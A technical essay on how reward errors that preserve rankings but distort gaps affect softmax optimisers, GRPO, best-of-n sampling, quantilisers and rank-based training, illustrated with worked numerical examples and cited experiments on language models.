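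A well-known weakness of Luce's assumption is that adding a copy of one option makes the other options less likely to be chosen. Suppose a commuter drives half the time and takes a red bus half the time, and then an otherwise identical blue bus starts running on the same route. Under Luce's rule, the commuter now drives only a third of the time, even though the new bus gives them no reason to drive less. An optimiser with an entropy bonus has the same problem whenever someone splits one option into two copies. An optimiser with a reference policy avoids it, provided that the two copies divide the original option's reference probability between them.

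### Several steps, and what behaviour reveals

There are two common ways to build a softmax policy for a task with several steps. A *Boltzmann-rational* policy applies the softmax rule to the value each action would have if every later choice were optimal. A *maximum causal entropy* policy uses values that account for its own later randomness, with an entropy bonus at every step.

Suppose one action leads to a certain reward of 6, while another leads to a choice between rewards of 6 and 5. Both actions are worth 6 if the later choice is optimal, so a Boltzmann-rational policy takes each half the time. At β = 0.5, a maximum causal entropy policy takes the second action 62% of the time, because its objective also rewards entropy in the later choice.

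Both kinds of policy tolerate exactly the same errors. For a fixed environment and a fixed β, Skalse and colleagues prove that two rewards lead to the same softmax policy if and only if they differ only by potential shaping and redistribution over successor states. In the running example, every choice leads straight to the end, where the potential must be zero, so shaping can only subtract the starting potential from every reward, which again amounts to adding a constant.

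An exact maximiser's choices stay the same under many reward changes that alter a softmax policy, including multiplication by a positive constant and the earlier reward that treated a spelling mistake as worse than a catastrophe. A softmax policy takes both actions sometimes, so its reward has to produce the right relative frequency. Any reward change that leaves the softmax policy unchanged is also safe for an exact maximiser in the same environment.

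Because the policy is sensitive to the reward gaps, we can infer the gaps from it. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward from behaviour, and many of its methods assume that the person observed is a softmax optimiser. If someone chooses Good 88% of the time and Fair 12%, then β times the gap is about 2. We can't work out β and the gap separately from that number, but the choice probabilities do determine the ratios between gaps.

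The accuracy of the inferred gaps depends on the observer's assumptions about how the person chooses. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, stress that real people differ from the standard models in systematic ways, for example in how they discount the future and respond to risk. Even a small difference in the type of noise can make the inferred gaps badly wrong. Someone who always wants Good but presses a random button one time in ten ends up with Good 93% of the time, and with Fair and Poor 3.3% of the time each. An observer who assumes softmax noise concludes that Fair and Poor are equally good, when the true gap between them is 6.

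### How fast the sensitivity fades

As β grows, the chance of choosing a worse option falls roughly in proportion to exp(−β × gap), where the gap is how far the option's proxy reward is below that of the best option. The table gives the expected true utility the optimiser loses compared with always choosing Good.

| β | True utility | Convex proxy | Concave proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3.85 | 3.85 | 3.86 |
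| 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 1.02 |
| 1 | 0.072 | 0.007 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.0013 | 0.00001 | 0.044 |
| 4 | 0.0000005 | almost 0 | 0.0005 |

Order-preserving distortions matter most at intermediate values of β. At β = 0.05, the optimiser barely responds to reward, so the results in all three columns are similarly poor. The results are also similar at β = 4, because all three are nearly perfect.

How large β has to be depends on the gap between the best option and the next best. The concave proxy shrinks the gap between Good and Fair by a factor of 1.8, so the optimiser needs a β about 1.8 times as large to avoid Fair as well as it would under the true reward. A proxy that scored Fair at 9.9 would need a β forty times as large. The ranking alone is enough as β goes to infinity, but a real system with a fixed β might be far from that limit.

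None of this carries over to gambles. Suppose the agency's new translation program has a 40% chance of producing Good. Under the convex proxy it scores 4 and the old program 3.6, so a softmax optimiser makes the wrong choice 55% of the time at β = 0.5 and 98% of the time at β = 10. The expected regret, measured against always keeping the old program, rises from 1.1 to nearly 2. A stronger optimiser gets closer to the exact maximiser, and if the exact maximiser is wrong, that makes matters worse. (Heavy-tailed reward errors, which create a few hugely overrated outcomes, can cause trouble even without gambles.)

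### Policies still in training

We have assumed so far that the optimiser trains until it reaches its best policy. Training usually stops before then, and reward gaps also determine how quickly a policy improves.

A softmax policy with two actions stores a score for each, θ₁ and θ₂, and chooses action 1 with probability p = exp(θ₁)/(exp(θ₁) + exp(θ₂)). The reward gap is Δ = r₁ − r₂. This setup omits the penalty for now.

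1. The expected reward is J = p·r₁ + (1 − p)·r₂.
2. Raising θ₁ slightly raises p at a rate of p(1 − p), so J rises at a rate of p(1 − p)Δ. Raising θ₂ lowers J at the same rate.
3. Gradient ascent moves each score in proportion to its effect on J. With learning rate η, the log-odds L = θ₁ − θ₂ therefore grow at a rate of 2ηp(1 − p)Δ.

In the exact solution, L + sinh L, where sinh L = (e^L − e^−L)/2, rises at the constant rate ηΔ, so the time needed to get from one probability to another is inversely proportional to the gap. With η = 1 and Fair as the only alternative, raising the chance of Good from 10% to 90% takes 3.3 units of time under true utility, 2.1 under the convex proxy and 5.9 under the concave proxy. The chance of Good eventually approaches 100% under all three, but if training stops after 4 units, it is 93%, 97% and 75% respectively.

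An action's starting probability matters even more than the reward gap. Under true utility, reaching the same final probability takes 15 units if the action starts at 1% instead of 10%, and 128 if it starts at 0.1%. The policy seldom tries a rare action, so it learns little about it, however good the action is.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses almost the same equation to predict which behaviours will spread during a language model's reinforcement learning. The developers trained the model with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which generates several replies to a prompt and measures how many standard deviations each reply's reward is above or below the group's average. The log-odds of a behaviour that appears in a share π of replies grow in proportion to gπ(1 − π), where g is the behaviour's reward advantage in standard deviations. The developers found that the equation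 predicted changes in behaviour more accurately than initial frequency alone did. They fitted its one unknown constant to a single training run.

Dividing reward gaps by the standard deviation removes the effect of the choice of unit. If a group contains only two different rewards, it also removes the effect of the gap's size, so the result is the same whether the rewards differ by 0.01 or by 10. GRPO then responds only to which reply is better. With three different rewards, the relative sizes of the gaps still affect the result. For a model that produces Poor, Fair and Good equally often, the gap between Good and Fair is 0.97 standard deviations under true utility, 1.55 under the convex proxy and 0.53 under the concave one.

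A behaviour can also spread without earning any reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology that relates the change in a trait to its covariance with reproductive success, using reward in place of reproductive success. In one experiment, a hidden quality determined each action's reward, and a trait was correlated with that quality but had no effect on the reward. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and rarer when it was negative. If no action had the trait at the start, its frequency couldn't change. True utility also counts as a trait, and it increases only to the extent that it covaries with the proxy. Covariance depends on the size of the reward gaps, so two proxies that rank every action the same way can spread a trait at different speeds.

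Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. Its main purpose is to trace misaligned traits to the training pressures that cause them, so that developers can correct those pressures.

### Perfectly accurate and slow

With more than two possible replies, the natural measure of the gaps is *reward variance*, the variance of the scores across replies sampled from the model. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two sampled replies, so a pair that the model almost never produces contributes almost nothing. With only two possible replies, it is p(1 − p)Δ², where p is the probability of one reply and Δ is the gap between their scores, so a smaller gap means lower variance and slower learning.

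Razin and colleagues prove that low reward variance slows training for language models in general. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the reward variance to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises this minimum time tenfold. The limit applies to progress on both the true reward and the proxy. Earlier work had shown that low variance makes the gradient small at the start of training. The proof shows that the higher derivatives are small too, so the gradient can't grow quickly once training begins.

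The paper's second theorem shows that, for any starting policy, a reward model can rank every pair of replies correctly and still make the true reward take arbitrarily long to rise by a given amount. This happens when it gives almost the same score to every reply the policy is likely to produce. Another reward model can rank nearly every pair wrongly and yet raise the true reward quickly, because it scores one truly good reply far above all the others and can put the rest in nearly any order. The time needed is then at most proportional to one divided by the good reply's starting probability, much as in the two-action case.

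This theorem assumes exact gradients and a simplified policy with a separate adjustable score for every possible reply. It also compares extreme cases. At almost any level of accuracy, some reward models train the policy quickly and others slowly, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer inaccurate ones.

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained the language model Pythia-2.8B. An existing reward model, ArmoRM, served as the true reward, so they could measure true progress without asking people. They trained five proxies on different mixtures of *on-policy* pairs, sampled from the starting model, and *off-policy* pairs, taken from an existing dataset. They made a sixth proxy by compressing the true reward's gaps while keeping its ranking. This is a purely cardinal error, which is rare outside the laboratory. All the rewards had the same overall scale.

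| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on-policy | Accuracy off-policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Proxy, 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| Proxy, 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Proxy, 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| Proxy, 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True ranking, compressed gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

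The compressed reward ranked every pair correctly, but the true reward rose much more slowly under it than under less accurate proxies. For the first couple of passes through the training data, training on a proxy even raised the true reward more than training on the true reward did. The convex proxy had the same advantage, but this result comes from a real language model. It fits the theory, because the true reward had lower variance than all five learned proxies.

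After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with on-policy accuracy and −0.51 with off-policy accuracy. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. The negative correlations may not generalise, since the comparison covers only a handful of reward models, including one that Razin and colleagues built to be accurate but slow to optimise.

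Accuracy mattered more as training went on. With a proxy, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell, as the model began to exploit the proxy's mistakes. Models trained with accurate reward models usually moved less far from the starting model, in KL divergence, to reach a given true reward. A high-variance proxy is therefore most attractive when training is short, as it often is in practice.

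### The best teacher depends on the pupil

Reward variance depends on what the model currently produces, so one model can learn quickly from a reward while another learns slowly from it. Suppose a strong model produces Fair and Good equally often. The reward variance is 4 under true utility, 10.2 under the convex proxy and 1.3 under the concave one. For a weak model that produces Poor and Fair equally often, the variances are 9, 3.2 and 15 respectively. The strong model therefore learns faster from the convex proxy than from the concave one, and the reverse holds for the weak model, even though all three rewards rank the outcomes identically.

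Razin and colleagues proved a general version of this and tested it by training several language models from the Pythia and Llama-3.2 families with four public reward models. The reward models' accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark ranged from 65.4 to 90.9. The reward model that produced the largest true gain differed from one language model to another, and it was not always the most accurate. High variance makes a language model learn a reward quickly, whether or not the reward is right. The least accurate reward model had the highest variance for every language model, and training with it raised its own proxy reward the most but did not produce the largest true gain.

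An evaluator should therefore measure both accuracy and variance on replies from the model that is about to be trained. A published accuracy score is based on other models' replies and doesn't measure how large the reward gaps are.

### Rescaling rewards on purpose

If reward gaps affect both learning speed and the final policy, a developer could choose them deliberately. Multiplying every reward by a constant achieves little. If the penalty weight grows by the same factor, the best policy stays the same and the larger gradient has the same effect as a higher learning rate. If the penalty weight stays fixed, the multiplication also raises β. Speeding up some lessons relative to others requires a nonlinear rescaling, which generally changes the final softmax policy as well.

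Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, bend the scale for a different purpose. Developers often add up separate rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness, so a very helpful reply can earn a high total even if it is dangerous. The remedy borrows from the Inada conditions, which economists use to describe goods that are vital when scarce and worth less and less when plentiful. Rewards below a chosen threshold count for more, and rewards above it have diminishing returns. In the version that worked best, the threshold was 0:

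- a reward r of 0 or less becomes 2r
- a reward r above 0 becomes ln(1 + r).

Suppose reply A scores 5 for helpfulness and −2 for harmlessness, while reply B scores 1 for each. A has the higher total, 3 to 2. If we transform only the harmlessness scores, so that −2 becomes −4 and 1 becomes ln 2 ≈ 0.7, A's total falls to 1 and B's to about 1.7, so B wins. The transformation is strictly increasing, so it never changes the order of two harmlessness scores. It can still change the order of the totals, as it does here, which is why it is used.

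Maura-Rivero and colleagues applied it to the harmlessness reward while training Gemma 2B, a small language model, and compared the result with a model trained on the plain sum. A larger Gemma model acted as judge. On harmlessness, the new model won 75% of the comparisons that had a winner, but more than half of the comparisons were ties. Counting each tie as half a win lowers its win rate to 61%. On helpfulness, its win rate was 52% by either measure, so the gain in harmlessness did not visibly reduce helpfulness.

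The steeper penalty seems to matter more than the diminishing returns. Harmlessness fell slightly when either was removed. Helpfulness fell sharply without the penalty, because the model often avoided answering, but rose slightly without the diminishing returns. These results come from one small model and an automated judge from the same family, so they are encouraging at most.

The experiment didn't test learning speed, but the formula implies that the logarithm slows learning where it shrinks reward gaps. It reduces the gap between Good and Fair from 4 to 0.45. At β = 0.5, the odds of Good against Fair drop from 7.4 to 1.25, and with two actions the policy takes almost nine times as long to learn the difference. That may be acceptable when avoiding bad replies is the priority. For a model that already avoids them and needs to get from Fair to Good, a developer would want a transformation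 that widens the gap between Fair and Good.

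## Optimisers that use only ranks: what they ignore and what that costs

A softmax optimiser chooses at random and is sensitive to the sizes of reward gaps because it calculates its probabilities from them. Randomness alone doesn't cause this sensitivity, since another optimiser can choose at random using only the order of the rewards. No order-preserving distortion can change how often that optimiser picks each option.

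### Best-of-n sampling

*Best-of-n sampling* is a simple way to get better replies from a language model without further training.

1. Draw n replies independently from a base policy, such as the model as it stands.
2. Score each reply with the reward function.
3. Return the reply with the highest score.

The draws are random, but the scores are used only in the third step, which depends only on their order. Suppose the base policy produces Poor, Fair and Good equally often, and n = 2.

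- The result is Poor only if both draws are Poor, which has probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9.
- The result is Fair or worse if neither draw is Good, which has probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. Subtracting the 1/9 for Poor leaves 3/9 for Fair.
- In the remaining 5/9 of cases the result is Good.

This calculation doesn't use utilities, so the probabilities are the same under true utility, the convex proxy and the concave proxy, whereas the softmax optimiser's probabilities differed across all three.

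*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives the general formula. Best-of-n returns a given reply with probability Fⁿ − (F⁻)ⁿ, where F is the chance that one draw scores no higher than that reply and F⁻ is the chance that one draw scores strictly lower.

Best-of-n ignores correct information about the size of the gaps between scores, as well as errors in them. In the example, best-of-2 raises expected true utility from 5.33 to 7.56. If Fair were worth only 0.1, avoiding it would matter much more, but best-of-2 would still return it a third of the time, and expected utility would be 5.59. In that case, a softmax optimiser with the correct scores and β = 0.5 would return Good about 140 times as often as Fair.

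### Win rate and divergence

A common measure of success is the *win rate*, the chance that a policy's reply beats a fresh reply from the base policy, with a tie counting as half a win. Best-of-n picks the best of n replies from the base policy, and its pick is then compared with one fresh reply. When there are so many possible replies that ties are negligible, each of these n + 1 replies is equally likely to be the best, and best-of-n loses only if the fresh one is. Its win rate is therefore n/(n + 1).

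We can find its KL divergence from the base policy in a similar way. Let u be the share of base replies that a given reply beats, so that u runs evenly from 0 to 1 under the base policy. All n draws fall below u with probability uⁿ, so best-of-n multiplies the probability of a reply at u by n·uⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is the average logarithm of this factor. Under best-of-n the average of ln u is −1/n, so

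KL = ln n + (n − 1) × (−1/n) = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

Best-of-2 wins 67% of the time at a divergence of 0.19, and best-of-10 wins 91% of the time at 1.40.

Beirami and colleagues prove that both formulas are only upper limits when the same reply can come up twice. In the running example, best-of-2 has a win rate of 35/54, about 65%, and a divergence of 0.16. However large n is, the win rate can't exceed 5/6 and the divergence can't exceed ln 3 ≈ 1.10, although the second formula grows without limit. For language models, the formulas are accurate when every reply is improbable, but inaccurate for prompts with few likely replies, such as "What is the capital of France?"

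Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, asked which policy has the highest win rate for a given KL divergence from the base policy. A policy's win rate is the average u of its replies, so the problem is to maximise average u with a KL penalty. This is the softmax problem with u in place of the reward. Its solution multiplies each base probability by a factor proportional to exp(c·u) for some constant c, so it has the softmax form but depends only on ranks.

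Best-of-n comes very close to the highest win rate possible at its divergence. For best-of-2, that maximum is 67.6%, and best-of-2 itself reaches 66.7%. The difference shrinks as n grows. Gui and colleagues chose win rate as the goal because comparisons determine a reward only up to an increasing transformation, so expected reward would have no fixed meaning. Their result therefore does not show how much true utility best-of-n gains.

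Gui and colleagues also assume that the reward ranks replies correctly. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, allow for a proxy that ranks two replies from the base policy wrongly with probability ε. They show that two terms limit how far best-of-n's win rate can fall short of that of any target policy a developer might hope to match. One is roughly proportional to nε, because best-of-n makes no reply more than n times as likely as it is under the base policy. The other covers the risk that n draws include nothing as good as the target policy's replies, and it shrinks as n grows. With a well-chosen n, best-of-n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor among all methods that only sample replies and score them.

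Earlier work had found best-of-n suboptimal for expected true reward. Sriraman and Block reply that win rate is often the more natural goal, since developers usually observe comparisons and never the true reward as a number. But they also prove that a small ε doesn't limit the loss of expected reward. Suppose one base reply in 1,000 contains a fatal medical error and has a true reward of −10,000, but gets the highest proxy score. The proxy ranks only about 0.2% of pairs incorrectly. Best-of-10 returns the fatal reply about 1% of the time, which lowers the win rate by at most a percentage point but raises the expected loss due to fatal errors from 10 to about 100.

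### Choosing at random from the top

A *quantiliser* picks at random from the top fraction of options. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed it in a paper for a 2016 workshop, as a safer alternative to exact maximisation when the utility function omits something important. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of a program that has to make money on the stock market and causes a crash because its utility function doesn't penalise crashes.

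*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) defines quantilization formally. The procedure starts from a base distribution, such as the actions of human traders. It ranks the actions by proxy reward and works down from the top until their base probabilities add up to q. If the last action's probability would take the total past q, only the part that fits is counted. The procedure then chooses among these actions at random, in proportion to their counted probabilities.

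When Poor, Fair and Good are equally likely and q = 1/2, the top half of the base distribution contains all of Good (1/3) and half of Fair (1/6). Dividing by q gives Good a probability of 2/3 and Fair 1/3, again under all three reward functions. At q = 1 the quantiliser samples from the base distribution, and as q approaches 0 it becomes an exact maximiser over the actions the base distribution includes.

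The main attraction of a quantiliser is that it limits harm. It makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as under the base distribution, so for any measure of harm that is never negative, the expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. If human traders cause a crash with one action in a million, a quantiliser that uses the top 1% of their actions (q = 0.01) causes one with at most one action in 10,000. This holds even if the proxy ranks crashes first, and nobody has to estimate how bad a crash is. Choosing q does require cardinal information, because a developer has to decide whether the gain from a smaller q is worth the larger possible harm.

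The same kind of limit applies to best-of-n, with n in place of 1/q. Beirami and colleagues derive the win rate and divergence of sampling until a reply reaches a threshold, a procedure that produces the same distribution as a quantiliser. When ties are negligible, the results are as follows.

| Method | Largest increase in any reply's probability | Win rate | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-2 | 2 times | 66.7% | 0.19 |
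| Top half | 2 times | 75% | 0.69 |
| Best-of-4 | 4 times | 80% | 0.64 |
| Best-of-10 | 10 times | 90.9% | 1.40 |
| Top tenth | 10 times | 95% | 2.30 |

A quantiliser is better if the developer worries more about a rare disaster becoming much more likely, because it wins more often for a given limit on how much any output's probability can increase. Best-of-n wins more often for a given divergence from the base policy, so it is better if the developer worries more about general drift.

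Quantilisers rank actions by expected utility, so an order-preserving distortion of those expected utilities does not change what they do, but an order-preserving distortion of the utilities of individual outcomes can. Suppose the base distribution picks the agency's old and new translation programs equally often, q is 1/2, and the new program has a 50% chance of a Good translation. With the true utility, the old program's expected utility is 6 and the new one's is 5, so the quantiliser always uses the old program. With the convex proxy, the old program scores 3.6 and the new one 5, so it always uses the new program.

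MIRI also warns that ordinary quantilisers behave poorly in repeated decisions, probably because increases in likelihood multiply across decisions. If a disaster requires ten particular actions in a row and each can become ten times as likely, the whole sequence can become ten billion times as likely.

Carey shows that the quantiliser's guarantee also depends on the direction of the proxy's errors. It is the best available guarantee if there is a limit to how far the proxy can underrate an action. Without that limit, imitation or plain optimisation offers a better one. Carey then trained quantilisers on human demonstrations of three simulated tasks with faulty proxies. In one, the proxy rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward instead of travelling forward. Quantilisers achieved more true reward than the proxy's optimiser on all three tasks. A quantiliser that used the top 1% of demonstrations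 also clearly beat plain imitation on the hopping task, but quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two, including the only task where the theory gave a guarantee.

### Training on ranks

A developer can also use ranks during training. Policy-gradient methods give each sampled reply an *advantage*, a number that determines how strongly the update makes the reply more or less likely. In GRPO, the advantage is the reply's reward minus the average reward for a group of replies to the same prompt, divided by the group's standard deviation. It therefore depends on the relative sizes of the gaps between rewards, but not on their level or unit.

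A *win-rate advantage* ignores the relative sizes too. It compares a reply with each of the others in its group, counts 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss, and takes the average. Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, use a similar rule, Group Ordinal Policy Optimization. The best reply gets 2, the worst gets −2 and the rest are evenly spaced between them. For a group that contains one Poor, one Fair and one Good reply, the advantages are:

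| Method | Poor | Fair | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, true utility | −1.30 | 0.16 | 1.14 |
| GRPO, convex proxy | −1.10 | −0.23 | 1.32 |
| GRPO, concave proxy | −1.38 | 0.43 | 0.95 |
| Win rate, all three | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| GOPO, all three | −2 | 0 | 2 |

The convex proxy changes the sign of Fair's advantage under GRPO, so training discourages a reply that training on true utility would slightly encourage. The two rank-based methods give the same update whichever scale the developer uses.

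Choi and colleagues argue that ranks suit reward models, because developers train these models on comparisons and their scores show which reply is better more reliably than how much better it is. They trained three Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, on summarising, chatting and following instructions. GPT-5 judged the summaries and chats. At matched points in training, it preferred the GOPO model's replies to the GRPO model's most of the time, by up to about 60% to 40%. At the end of training, the 8-billion-parameter GOPO model won 54–59% of comparisons, but the 4-billion-parameter one won only 49–54% on summaries. GOPO reached GRPO's best validation reward in about half as many steps.

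Some of that speed may come from larger updates rather than from the use of ranks. With eight replies in a group, GOPO's advantages have about 1.7 times the variance of GRPO's, and Choi and colleagues note that the larger updates also move the model away from its starting point faster.

Even spacing can also penalise good replies. Suppose a group contains seven Good replies with nearly identical scores and one Poor reply. GRPO gives each Good reply about 0.38 and the Poor one −2.65. GOPO gives the lowest-scoring Good reply −1.43, almost as bad as the −2 it gives the Poor one. Comparisons that allow ties avoid this by treating the Good replies as equal, which gives each of them 0.14 and the Poor one −1.

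### Comparing whole outcomes or single steps

*Ordinal Credit Assignment* (Yu, 2026) extends win-rate training to tasks with many steps. The method makes several attempts from the same starting state. At a given time, it compares the reward each unfinished attempt earns from then on, and credits each attempt's current action with its average result against the others.

An increasing transformation of these totals leaves every comparison unchanged, and so every advantage. Transforming the reward for each step before summing can change them, as in the earlier example where taking the logarithm of each step's reward made the worse of two plans score higher. Win-rate training therefore protects against distortions of whatever the judge compares, but not against distortions of the step rewards before they are summed.

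Yu proves that the method works well when outcomes are certain. In a single choice, a softmax policy stops changing only when every action it uses has the same reward. If some unused action is better, giving it even a tiny probability makes that probability grow. If the policy uses only the best actions, small departures from them die out. The probability of the best actions can still fall along the way, because a common second-best action can gain probability faster than a rare best one. It was falling in 3.2% of the 200,000 cases in a random search.

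For tasks with several steps, Yu shows that the average update replaces each attempt's later reward with its win rate against the other attempts still running. The update also gives less weight to late steps that few attempts reach. When the environment is deterministic and the policy's later choices are fixed, this update ranks actions in their true order. A best policy is again stable, while a policy with a better action available on its path is unstable.

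The condition about later choices is necessary because a policy that chooses randomly later makes the outcome of its present action random. In 300 random deterministic environments with fully random policies, the update ranked 107 of 5,011 pairs of actions (2.1%) in the wrong order. It is not known whether the method always reaches a best policy in realistic settings.

### A gamble that usually wins

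When outcomes depend on chance, win rates can favour the wrong option. Yu considers a choice between a certain reward of 0 and a gamble that gives 1 with probability 0.9 and −20 otherwise. The gamble's mean is 0.9 − 2 = −1.1, so an optimiser of expected reward chooses the certain 0. But the gamble wins nine comparisons out of ten. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, its average result is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so win-rate training moves towards it. Win-rate training would still favour the gamble if the −20 were −20 million, as would the median maximiser.

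GRPO uses the actual rewards, but it can still favour an option that usually wins over one with a higher mean reward. Yu tested it on a choice of five options, one of which won 90% of comparisons but had a lower mean. GRPO settled on that option in all 20 runs, as did win-rate training. When Yu used the rewards without dividing by the group's standard deviation, all 20 runs settled on the option with the highest mean.

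The division is what hides the loss. Suppose a group of eight attempts contains four of the certain option and four of the gamble.

1. With probability 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66, all four gambles pay 1. The standard deviation is 0.5, and each gamble gets an advantage of 1.
2. With probability 0.29, exactly one gamble loses. The loss of 20 raises the standard deviation to 6.8, which shrinks every advantage in the group. The four gambles now average only −0.31.
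3. Including the rarer cases with more losses, the gamble's average advantage is about 0.54, so the update favours it.

If the loss grew without limit, the average would fall only to about 0.52, because a larger loss also increases the divisor. GRPO keeps the relative sizes of gaps within a group, but it gives a group that contains a disaster no more influence than a group whose rewards differ only slightly.

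Leaving out the division also has risks. When Yu multiplied every reward by 1,000, training on undivided rewards missed the best option in 6 of 20 runs. In a test with heavy-tailed noise, it missed in 2. GRPO and win-rate training found the best option in every run of both tests.

### Does training need the magnitudes?

Yu also tested win-rate training on three standard simulated tasks: landing a spacecraft (LunarLander), hopping on one leg (Hopper) and running on two (HalfCheetah). Yu compared it with GRPO and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which both trained on the actual rewards. PPO is older than GRPO and also trains a *critic*, a network that predicts future reward. Each figure is the average final score over ten runs, with a 95% confidence interval.

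| Task | Training steps | Win-rate training | Training on actual rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 2 million | 262 ± 4 | GRPO: 252 ± 13 |
| LunarLander | 3 million | 262 ± 4 | PPO: 235 ± 18 |
| Hopper | 3 million | 1,881 ± 414 | GRPO: 1,914 ± 417 |
| Hopper | 5 million | 2,057 ± 393 | PPO: 1,978 ± 386 |
| HalfCheetah | 3 million | 1,481 ± 162 | GRPO: 1,622 ± 208 |
| HalfCheetah | 3 million | 1,481 ± 162 | PPO: 4,488 ± 1,026 |

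Discarding the magnitudes did not hurt performance on LunarLander, where win-rate training matched GRPO and beat PPO. The Hopper results varied too much between runs to rule out a moderate difference. On HalfCheetah, PPO scored about three times as much as win-rate training. GRPO also used the full rewards but scored only slightly more than win-rate training, so the lost magnitudes probably explain little of PPO's lead. When Yu added a critic trained on the same comparisons, the HalfCheetah score rose to 2,196, still less than half of PPO's.

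The comparisons in these tests came from the true rewards and were error-free. Yu then reversed about a quarter of them on LunarLander. Random reversals lowered the final score from 262 to 70, although the version with a critic still scored 259. When the reversals fell mostly on near-ties, the score was 258, because clear comparisons kept nearly their full weight. A judge that often favoured whichever attempt came first lowered the score only to 250, because the order of presentation was unrelated to the actions and the bias cancelled out on average.

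### Judges that compare and judges that score

Using only ranks is more attractive if judges compare more reliably than they score. Yu gave 2,046 written descriptions of LunarLander flights to two AI models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and the weaker Flash-Lite, and measured how often their judgements ordered a pair of flights the same way as the true reward.

| Judge | Scoring each flight from 0 to 10 | Ranking a group | Comparing two |
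|---|---|---|---|
| Flash-Lite | 57.1% | 64.3% | 65.2% |
| Flash | 55.3% | 65.7% | 66.0% |

Much of the difference comes from ties. Flash gave 731 flights a score of 9 and 274 a score of 0, so half of its scored pairs were tied, and each tie counts as half right. The stronger model was better at ranking but worse at scoring.

Accuracy was only 66% partly because of how the true reward scored flights that ran out of time. Both judges always ranked crashes below other endings, but they often disagreed with the reward about these flights. In 76% of them, the craft was already standing still on both legs. The simulator withheld the landing bonus because the engines were still firing slightly, a condition not mentioned in the judges' instructions.

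Training with an AI judge was harder. Yu added a requirement to land on the left half of the pad, which isn't part of the simulator's reward, and used Flash-Lite's rankings as the only signal. Before training, the judge preferred left landings in 98% of pairs. In the first five runs, every final flight crashed, because nearly all comparisons early in training are between two crashes and the descriptions had too little detail to distinguish a near-landing from a high-speed impact. After Yu added speeds and leg contact to the descriptions, 99% of the flights that didn't crash ended on the left, against 52% for PPO trained on the simulator's reward. But only 27% of flights landed, against 92% when the comparisons came from the true objective. An ordinal signal can convey a goal that hasn't been written as a formula, but only if the judge can rank the failures that occur early in training.

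### Weighing scale errors against rare losses

Ranks are a good choice when we can trust the order of the rewards but not their scale, and no outcome is far worse than the rest. Summaries and ordinary chat probably meet these conditions, but medical advice doesn't. The agency's new translation program beats the old one in 99% of comparisons between single documents, but its expected utility is far lower because it has a 1% risk of a fatal error.

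Like counting wins, ranking replies within each prompt gives a vital prompt no more influence than a trivial one, since GOPO assigns the best reply an advantage of 2 in both cases.

One remedy is for the judge to compare totals over many trials instead of single results. With batches of 100 documents, most of the new program's totals include at least one death, so the old program usually wins. The total from ten plays of Yu's gamble is positive only 35% of the time, so the certain option wins. The judge still only has to say which total is better, but the totals include losses that single results usually miss. The drawback is that rare losses can require very large batches. The new program becomes the worse choice once its fatal risk exceeds about 1 in 2,500, but at that risk, batches would need about 1,700 documents for the old program to win even half the comparisons.

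## Testing a distorted reward as the optimiser gets stronger

A developer who has tested a reward with one optimiser may later train for longer, draw more samples or give the system new tools. Errors that made no difference in the test can then determine what the system does. To anticipate this, the developer needs a measure that detects the errors relevant to the optimiser. The meaning of "stronger" also matters, because searching harder, predicting better and having more actions to choose from have different effects.

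### Measuring the error

The table applies several measures to three proxies for Poor, Fair and Good, whose true values are 0, 6 and 10. The reversed proxy scores Fair slightly above Good, which is an ordinal error at the top of the ranking.

| Proxy | Score for Fair | Pairwise accuracy | STARC distance | Worst regret over all gambles | Regret of exact maximiser, certain outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
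| Convex | 3.6 | 100% | 0.27 | 2.4 | 0 |
| Concave | 7.75 | 100% | 0.19 | 1.75 | 0 |
| Reversed | 10.5 | 67% | 0.45 | 4.3 | 4 |

Pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs that a proxy ranks correctly, detects the reversal but neither of the cardinal errors. It suits best-of-2 because, if the pairs are random draws from a language model's own replies, it equals the chance that best-of-2 returns the better of its two draws. It is much less useful for best-of-n with a large n or for an exact maximiser, because the choice then depends on a few replies at the top of the ranking, which hardly affect an average over pairs. Rank correlation gives more weight to outcomes that move a long way in the ranking, but it has the same weakness, as the example of one misplaced outcome in a million showed.

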